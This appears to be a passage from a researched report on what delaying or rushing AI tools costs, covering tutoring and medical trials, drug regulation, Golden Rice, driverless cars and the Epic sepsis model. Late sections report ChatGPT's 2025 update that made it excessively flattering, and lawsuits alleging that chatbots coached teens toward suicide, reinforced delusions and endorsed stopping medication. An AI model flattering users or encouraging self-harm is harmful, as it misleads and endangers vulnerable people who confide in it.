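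The totals are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the Sierra Leone effect alone gives a range of $0.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The 15% figure is disputable too. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, uses a baseline of 20% to 30% per standard deviation in its work on poorer countries, which would raise the Sierra Leone total to between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion. In another of the center's studies, which followed Indonesian children into adulthood, those who had scored well in reading and maths earned roughly 11% more, after allowing for family background.

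Economists have disagreed even more widely about what American pupils lost in the pandemic. According to LA School Report, Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger estimated that the loss would cut pupils' future earnings by 1.6%, while Eric Hanushek and Bradley Strauss estimated 5% to 6%.

All these conversions assume that a gain in June still matters when the pupil is 30. The first year's gains in Tennessee were too small for Oreopoulos and Low to tell whether they lasted even until the autumn. If half of a gain fades, half of the money is probably lost too.

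The Tennessee total also includes gains that may have come from the exercises rather than the AI tutor, and pupils could still do the exercises during a delay. If the exercises explain nearly all of the gain, most of the $4.5 billion is not a cost of delay. However, at about $15 per pupil per year, the exercises and tutor together would be worth buying even if their true benefit were 1% of the estimate.

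### Putting a value on life and health

Governments that need to compare lives with money often use the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain how US agencies calculate it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers ask people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or infer it from their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

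The value of a statistical life is usually the same whether the person who dies is 25 or 85, while quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) give more weight to people with more healthy years ahead of them. American researchers often treat $50,000 per QALY as the most a treatment should cost, but Shulman and Thornley say this threshold has no particular moral significance and is out of date. Adjusting it for inflation and economic growth since 1995 would raise it above $100,000.

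The choice of method can change the estimate several-fold. A man who dies of tuberculosis at 45, and would otherwise have lived in good health to 70, loses 25 QALYs, worth $2.5 million at $100,000 each. An analyst using the value of a statistical life would put the loss at $11.8 million. The $100,000 and the $11.8 million are both US figures, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety. Local figures would give the same death in rural Ethiopia a far lower value, which is a good reason to report lives and QALYs before converting them into dollars.

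Analysts also discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies have used rates from 2% to 7% a year. An extra $1,000 of pay that a pupil earns 30 years from now is worth $412 today at 3%, but only $131 at 7%. The choice of rate can therefore change the estimated cost of delaying a tutor by a factor of about three, even if analysts agree on how well the tutor works.

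Discounting also offers a check on the shifted adoption curve. At a 3% discount rate, benefits of $30 million a year, continuing indefinitely, are worth $1 billion today. Delaying these benefits by a year reduces their value to $1 billion ÷ 1.03, or about $971 million. The delay therefore costs about $29 million, almost one year's benefit.

### What Americans would want for giving up AI

Trials cover only a few uses of AI. A broader approach is to estimate consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven sums between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each sum, the researchers estimated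 that the average user would want $124.50 to go without chatbots for a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, later put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. Chatbot companies' revenue would be a poor substitute for this estimate because so many people use the free versions. The companies earned only about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025.

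The $172 billion figure is an uncertain estimate of what a one-year delay to AI would cost Americans. The survey was hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. A minority of users also account for most of the total. The median user would give up chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped each user's value at $500, so the true average could be higher.

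Consumer surplus also measures what people want, which isn't always good for them. The Turkish pupils who used unrestricted GPT-4 on their practice problems might have demanded a lot of money to give it up, although they did worse in the test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out harms such as addiction and lost expertise, as well as any effect on scientific discovery.

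The biggest problem is that the survey compares having every chatbot with having none, while a pause in training would leave people with the chatbots they already use. A better guide to the cost of a pause is how much more people value AI as it improves. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly valuation rose by $26.50. If better models caused the whole rise, going without that improvement for a year would cost 115 million users about $37 billion, around a fifth of the headline figure. The true cost is probably lower, because people were also getting used to the tools. Later improvements may be worth less too, since Nguyen reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026. The total grew in those months only because more people were using AI.

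### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. Economists have since compared people in Italy with people in countries that had no ban, which lets them study an actual loss of access to AI rather than one that survey respondents imagine.

The first result came from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), who studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for software that disguises a user's location rose, and so did use of Tor, a network that also does this. The researchers thought the programmers had probably lost time finding ways round the ban.

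But the 50% figure refers to finished software releases, which only about 2.4% of the programmers made on a typical day. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall. A year later the same researchers replaced the paper with a study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It compared the four working days after the ban with four working days the week before and found no significant change in overall output. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them.

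Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that four days is too short to measure the effect, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Over four weeks, a 6.4% fall is about a day and a quarter of work per programmer.

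Financial analysts were affected as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that the Italian analysts' forecasts became less accurate.

The longer study is probably the better guide to how much productivity the average programmer lost in a month without ChatGPT. The effect on beginners is less clear, because Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT made them more productive, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they did better without it, at least for a few days.

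Banning a tool already in use also differs from delaying a new one. People who lose a tool have to change how they work, which they wouldn't have to do if they had never had it, so the Italian figures are too high as an estimate of the loss from a delay. But Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, and could reach ChatGPT through software that hid their location. Nobody can get round a pause in training that way, because the model doesn't exist. The tools of 2023 were also much weaker than today's, and a similar ban now would presumably set programmers back by far more than a day's work.

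### Common mistakes

The simplest way to exaggerate the harm done by a delay is to count every death during it. Bostrom uses the number of people who die each day in his argument about waiting for advanced AI, but a medical assistant available today could prevent only a small fraction of those deaths. In poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, according to research that Agweyu and colleagues cite, so there is a lot of room for better care. But suppose that 1,000 people die of treatable conditions during a delay, 600 of them after reaching a clinic. If the assistant would have been available to half of those 600 patients, and would have saved one in 20 of that half, the delay caused 15 of the 1,000 deaths.

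It is just as misleading to treat a system's accuracy in the laboratory as its effect. The Oxford chatbots scored about 95% when given the full facts. At that rate, 10 million people with a medical problem would get 9.5 million useful answers. But the people who used the chatbots did worse than the control group. Among 10 million people, that difference would mean at least 1.2 million fewer identifying a relevant condition.

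Ignoring take-up can be nearly as bad. For a million patients like those at the Chinese hospital, applying the chatbot's effect on its users to everyone gives an estimate of 270,000 fewer prescriptions, while using the measured effect of offering it to everyone gives 46,000.

Analysts can also forget the harms that a delay avoids, or subtract them twice. Suppose AI Consult prevents eight failures per 1,000 patients and causes three. A trial would show five fewer failures, so the estimate of 50,000 for 10 million visits already allows for the harm, and subtracting another 30,000 would count it twice. Analysts do need to subtract harms that the trial couldn't detect. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated advice could lose some of their own skill, which follow-up calls after 14 days would not reveal. If that loss caused one more failure per 1,000 visits, the estimate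 for a year's delay would fall from 50,000 failures to 40,000.

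## What did waiting cost with new drugs, Golden Rice and driverless cars?

In the 1970s, decades before people made the same argument about AI, economists began estimating how many people were harmed by delays to new medicines. Other researchers later made similar estimates for genetically modified Golden Rice and driverless cars. Some of these estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened.

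### The two mistakes a drug regulator can make

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is useless or dangerous, or it can reject or delay one that works. If it demands more evidence, it will approve fewer bad drugs, but more good ones will fail by chance and the rest will arrive later. Delaying a good drug is the less visible mistake, because the patients it harms rarely know that the drug could have helped them.

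The most notorious bad drug was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies had missing limbs or other defects as a result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved it for that use. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking the company for more evidence from September 1960 until late 1961, when doctors in countries that already sold the drug linked it to the defects, proving her right to wait. Her delay probably spared thousands of American babies. Patients lost very little by waiting, because they could take other sedatives.

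Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked. The law also gave the FDA more power over their trials on people. Kelsey had kept thalidomide out under the old law, so the disaster is a better argument for checking safety than for requiring proof that a drug works.

### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 law cost. Before the law, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient. Between 1963 and 1970, they introduced 16 a year. That fall would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that they were. He reasoned that if doctors had prescribed many useless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen as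 doctors learned that they didn't work. He combined this test with experts' ratings of individual drugs, and concluded that patients had lost far more in good drugs than they had saved on bad ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug spending.

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, put the law's cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. According to an earlier Reason article, Peltzman also estimated that two extra years of testing for every drug would do more harm than preventing a disaster like thalidomide would do good.

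Economists soon disputed the study, and the same journal published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975). The law may not explain the whole fall in new drugs. They became scarcer in Britain too, where the rules were looser, and thalidomide had probably made companies more careful everywhere. Peltzman also valued drugs by what people would pay for them. Reason expected the FDA's defenders to attack him there, by denying that consumers are good judges of whether a drug works. That objection would have had some merit, because most patients with a minor illness get better anyway. A doctor could prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, and its sales would hold up, which weakens the test Peltzman used to show that useless drugs were rare.

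His estimate also leaves out what patients do while they wait. Some take treatments that no regulator has checked, much as the man with the cough might use a general chatbot while a specialised tool is under review.

### A standard of proof for each disease

If delay costs more for some diseases than for others, it makes little sense to demand the same proof for all of them. A drug normally passes a trial only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, replaced this fixed threshold with the one that makes the expected harm from both mistakes as small as possible. In simplified form, that harm is

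P(useless) × α × H + P(works) × β × B

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. H is the harm from approving a useless drug, and B is the benefit lost by rejecting a working one. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. Isakov and colleagues set the weights for each disease using data on how much death and disability it causes in the United States.

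The 2015 working paper that the article builds on gave a best threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. The best threshold for prostate cancer, which usually progresses much more slowly, was 1.2%, stricter than the normal rule. By this standard, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and too lenient about others. The same reasoning would have kept thalidomide off the market, because B is very small for a sedative with good substitutes.

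Whether a looser threshold is worth adopting depends heavily on how promising the drugs were before the trial began. Suppose a trial is large enough that a working drug has an 80% chance of passing when the threshold lets through 2.5% of useless drugs. With a threshold that lets through 27.9% of useless drugs, the same drug would have about a 99% chance. If 10 of every 100 candidates work, the looser threshold would pass about two more good drugs and 23 more useless ones. It would be worth adopting only if a good drug helped patients at least 12 times as much as a useless one hurt them. If 50 of the 100 work, 1.4 times as much would be enough.

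The FDA has become more open to using what researchers know before a trial. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency's draft guidance treats this knowledge as evidence to state openly rather than as private belief.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children where poor families eat little besides rice. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but by 2014 no country had brought it into use.

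Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because of the delay. They treated approval as a choice that is hard to undo, which gives a government some reason to wait even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. On that basis, they calculated that the delay made sense only if the government expected the rice to do at least $199 million of harm a year, or about $1,400 for each of the roughly 140,000 life years lost annually. They took the $199 million as a measure of how much power the opponents of genetic modification had.

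All of this assumes that only the lack of approval kept the rice from farmers. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, published in Scientific American, argued that the rice was ready apart from regulatory approval. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, disagreed in a 2016 paper. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with varieties that farmers liked. In Philippine field trials reported in 2014, it yielded less than the local rice. If farmers could not have had a good variety before 2009, regulators would not be responsible for the losses before then, and well over half of the 1.4 million life years would drop out of the estimate.

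Supporters of the rice reply that breeders would have finished sooner if opponents had not made field trials so slow and expensive. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed the opposition for nearly all the failure. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, answered their critics and kept their conclusion that bad regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. It is hard to settle how much of the breeding delay the opponents caused, since nobody can observe the research that would have happened without them. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

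### RAND's model of driverless cars

Driverless cars are closer to AI tutors and medical assistants than new drugs or Golden Rice are, because they rely on an AI system that its makers can keep improving after release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explained that crashes were killing about 30,000 Americans a year, mostly through human error, so waiting for perfect cars would leave worse drivers on the road.

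In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built a model to estimate road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users choose the assumptions, such as how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, whether makers can upgrade old ones and how much more people drive. Kalra and Groves stressed that the model doesn't predict any of these things. They used it to compare allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

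RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against a human driver | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars reach about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

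Waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though the later cars are nearly perfect from the first day and people adopt them ten years faster. The number of lives saved each year is the number of deaths expected without driverless cars, times the share of miles the cars drive, times how much safer they are. If 40,000 people would otherwise die in a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save 400 lives, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

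A rough version of the model, with 40,000 deaths every year and steady growth in use, gives 840,000 lives saved with early release and 430,000 with late release. The ratio is nearly the same as RAND's. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 come from the first 15 years, when the cars are still imperfect. Early release saves more lives mainly because many more people already have good driverless cars in the 2040s and 2050s.

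In the rough version, though, waiting up to about six years would save more lives than early release, because people adopt the safer cars faster. This assumes that engineers could reach 90% in that time without any customers. Each further year of waiting then means 28,800 more deaths, the number the cars would prevent in a year at full adoption, as with any delay that simply shifts the adoption curve.

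Kalra and Groves thought such fast progress without customers was unlikely. They assumed that wide use would speed up improvement, because driverless cars learn from the miles they drive and a small test fleet covers few. They simulated 500 futures with different assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their finding that the 10% rule saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", and in the long term in every one they explored. According to the abstract of RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, waiting could at best save nearly as many lives, if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use.

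All five hundred futures come from one model, and in each of them people keep buying the cars after the early accidents. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than anything else. She thought the best rule probably lay between 10% and near perfection. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

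A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% rule. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road, so a fleet must drive very far before anyone can tell that it kills 10% fewer people. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that showing a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. A test fleet would need decades or centuries to drive that far.

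### What happened to Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors had not detected that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal safety regulator. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, staff tried to show officials a video of the dragging, but that part failed to play, and the company did not correct the report. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that California had suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, citing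 safety and the failure to disclose. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business, saying it would need too much time and money (GM, 2024).

Kalra had feared something like this, but it only partly happened. Cruise left the business, while its rival Waymo kept growing. It is also hard to blame Cruise's exit on a public that expected perfection. A careful human driver who had just run somebody over would get out and look before moving the car, and regulators punished Cruise for hiding what happened as well as for the crash itself. Liedtke (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the collision had derailed GM's ambitions, though the money the business still needed probably mattered too.

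### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the best data on the safety of driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. They had been in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that average human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. They had also been in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

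Waymo counts its own crashes, but its crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the calculation. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, because some streets are more dangerous than others. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. However, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

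The record covers five cities with little snow and excludes motorways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone, the outcome RAND modelled.

A 95% cut in serious crashes suggests that RAND was right to expect driverless cars to become far safer than human drivers. It doesn't test the rule of releasing them once they are 10% safer, because Waymo didn't follow that rule. Waymo's published totals also combine all versions of its software, so they don't show how safe the first ones were. The company cites RAND's study when it explains why it won't wait for perfection, but it approves each version only after extensive testing. Its approach looks more like Kalra's middle course than the 10% rule.

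RAND's dates have proved less accurate. In its early-release scenario, Americans could buy driverless cars in 2020, but most people who have ridden in one have done so by hailing a taxi. All the miles Waymo has ever driven come to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Companies have been slow to build the cars and expand from city to city, so a stricter safety rule would have postponed a much smaller benefit than the 2017 figures imply.

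### When the average hides a fault

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Phil Koopman says he thinks a good average safety record is necessary but not enough. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would accept that as a success. He wants the cars to meet several conditions at once, including obeying traffic laws and not shifting danger onto any particular group. He also warns that a software update can ruin a good safety record overnight.

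Waymo has had trouble with school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo said it finished updating the software by mid-November 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026 the federal regulator began examining whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles.

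This casts doubt on the assumption that use makes the cars safer. Waymo knew about the fault, had plenty of miles to learn from and had a strong reason to fix it, but the violations continued. The fault doesn't cancel out the 95%, but it means regulators have to look at particular dangers as well as the total.

### From crashes to lessons and medical advice

Waymo can make its comparison because crashes are obvious and get recorded, and because decades of police reports show how often human drivers crash. Tutors and medical assistants have no such record. If a chatbot tells the man with the cough to rest and he dies of tuberculosis two months later, its maker will probably never hear of it. There is also no single human standard to beat, because the baseline differs so much from person to person. This weakens the case for early release, because a company cannot learn from mistakes it never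 finds out about.

These tools are easier to test before release than driverless cars are, however. Fatal crashes are so rare that no test fleet can drive far enough to count them, whereas the Sierra Leone trial found a gain in maths within eight weeks. An education ministry learns a lot from a trial like that and gives up little by waiting a term for it. Medical assistants are harder to test than tutors but easier than cars. Researchers can soon tell whether one improves a clinician's notes, but even the large Kenyan trial could not show whether patients were healthier as a result.

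Averages can mislead with medical chatbots too, because a chatbot that gives good advice about colds and rashes could have an excellent overall score and still miss the few patients who are about to stop breathing. A regulator could follow Koopman and set a separate standard for emergencies, which a chatbot would have to meet however well it does on everything else.

The drug research suggests that the standard should also depend on who is waiting. For a patient in Stockholm with two radiologists, a mediocre AI system would add little and could do harm, so she loses little by waiting for strict proof. A person with signs of tuberculosis and no doctor within a day's journey is more like the patient with pancreatic cancer, and might reasonably accept a tool backed by weaker evidence. The tool would still need to be better than guessing, and the Nigerian study, in which AI comments barely improved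 health workers' plans, is a reason not to assume it would be.

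## What harm do imperfect systems do when they are released early?

A patient with no doctor nearby might reasonably accept an AI tool backed by weaker evidence, but its bad advice could injure her. Early release can also do slower damage if doctors get out of practice, patients stop trusting AI, or hospitals keep software that doesn't work. A delay may avoid these harms, but few trials have measured them.

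### One fault in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Quick treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a program to warn staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly start using such tools without testing them on their own patients.

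In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays. According to the NHLBI, a US government health institute, the program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis, which means there were roughly 6,000 false alarms in ten months.

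Epic had reported that its program gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this standard measure of accuracy, and the Michigan researchers got 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic identified and dated sepsis cases. Epic took the cases from hospital bills, which record sepsis inconsistently, and dated each one from the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed.

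The Michigan study didn't measure how many patients the program harmed. Doctors and nurses might still have caught the sepsis cases it missed, so a miss harmed a patient only if the lack of an alert reassured the staff. The false alarms took staff away from other patients, but nobody measured how much this harmed those patients.

Such a fault is more serious when many hospitals use the same software, because it can affect patients at all of them, whereas a careless doctor endangers only their own patients. A second opinion also gives less protection if the second hospital runs the same program.

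ChatGPT had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its answers excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later and described it as "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to Lawdragon (2026). RISE Health's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites OpenAI's estimate that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for answers about health. If a fault caused it to give dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them, 4,000 people a day would be affected.

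Defenders of early release can reply that shared software is also easier to repair. OpenAI corrected ChatGPT for everyone at once, whereas careless doctors can't all be retrained in a week. Epic was much slower, releasing a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues found the new version more accurate than the original in all four health systems they studied. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the original's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's, which still means between three and seven false alarms for every correct one.

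### Lawsuits over chatbots and young people

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had cut him off from his family and coached him towards his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

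OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the argument that free-speech law protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death. No jury will decide that either, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit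 linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In October eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of telling parents that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that its protections for different age groups are better than those of many rivals. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards, in August, 16 months after Adam Raine died (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

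Some of the newer lawsuits are about medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

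When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, the California court had not decided whether OpenAI was liable for any of the deaths. The lawsuits are good evidence that people in crisis confide in chatbots and that some conversations go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about how many people would be alive without chatbots.

A chatbot's effect on suicides would be hard to measure even with every chat history. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year if it didn't exist. Then 10,000 users would die that way even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have told it how they felt. If it led to 200 more deaths and prevented 300, it would save 100 lives on balance. Hardly anyone would hear about the deaths it prevented, though, even if the ones it caused led to lawsuits.

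The main reply to the lawsuits is the possibility of those 300. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* reports that many Americans turn to AI for support because psychiatrists and therapists are scarce. But if a few more months of work would have removed the dangerous conversations and kept the helpful ones, the company can't justify the deaths by pointing to the people it helped.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

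A tool can also make doctors worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 but kept doing some colonoscopies without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

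The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear how the centres chose which later patients to examine without AI, or report how long doctors spent looking. A doctor in a hurry will find fewer growths without having lost any skill. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this makes the fall more surprising.

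A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies done before, during and after their use of an AI tool.

| Colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
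| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. But for experienced doctors, the confidence interval does not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

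A three-year Japanese study also found no deskilling, but doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, highlights this difference and suggests that the tool may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter less. This study was observational too, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancer.

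In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the evidence for deskilling as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or a weak design. That classification seems fair, especially given the Norwegian result.

Even if the Polish figures are right, patients might gain overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. If doctors' detection rate falls by 6 points whenever they work without AI, a hospital's overall rate still rises as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies (8 × 0.43 ≈ 6 × 0.57). However, the trials may have exaggerated the gain if the doctors working without AI had already lost some skill by using it at other times.

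Making the tool more accurate before release wouldn't necessarily prevent deskilling and could make it worse, because a doctor who knows that a tool is nearly always right has less reason to look carefully herself. Regular practice without AI would probably help doctors more than a delay would, and the same may be true for pupils like those in Turkey who relied on GPT-4 for practice problems.

### Does a failure slow later adoption?

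If an early product fails badly, people may refuse a better one later, so a rushed release could itself cause delay. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn that medical AI companies could end up like Waymo, "probably safer overall, but struggling to gain public trust". This is a prediction that they don't test. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Can We Find an Ethical Approach to AI’s Future?*, cite a review of more than 100 publications that found lack of trust was holding back AI in health care. But people may distrust a tool because it is unfamiliar, even if no earlier product has failed them.

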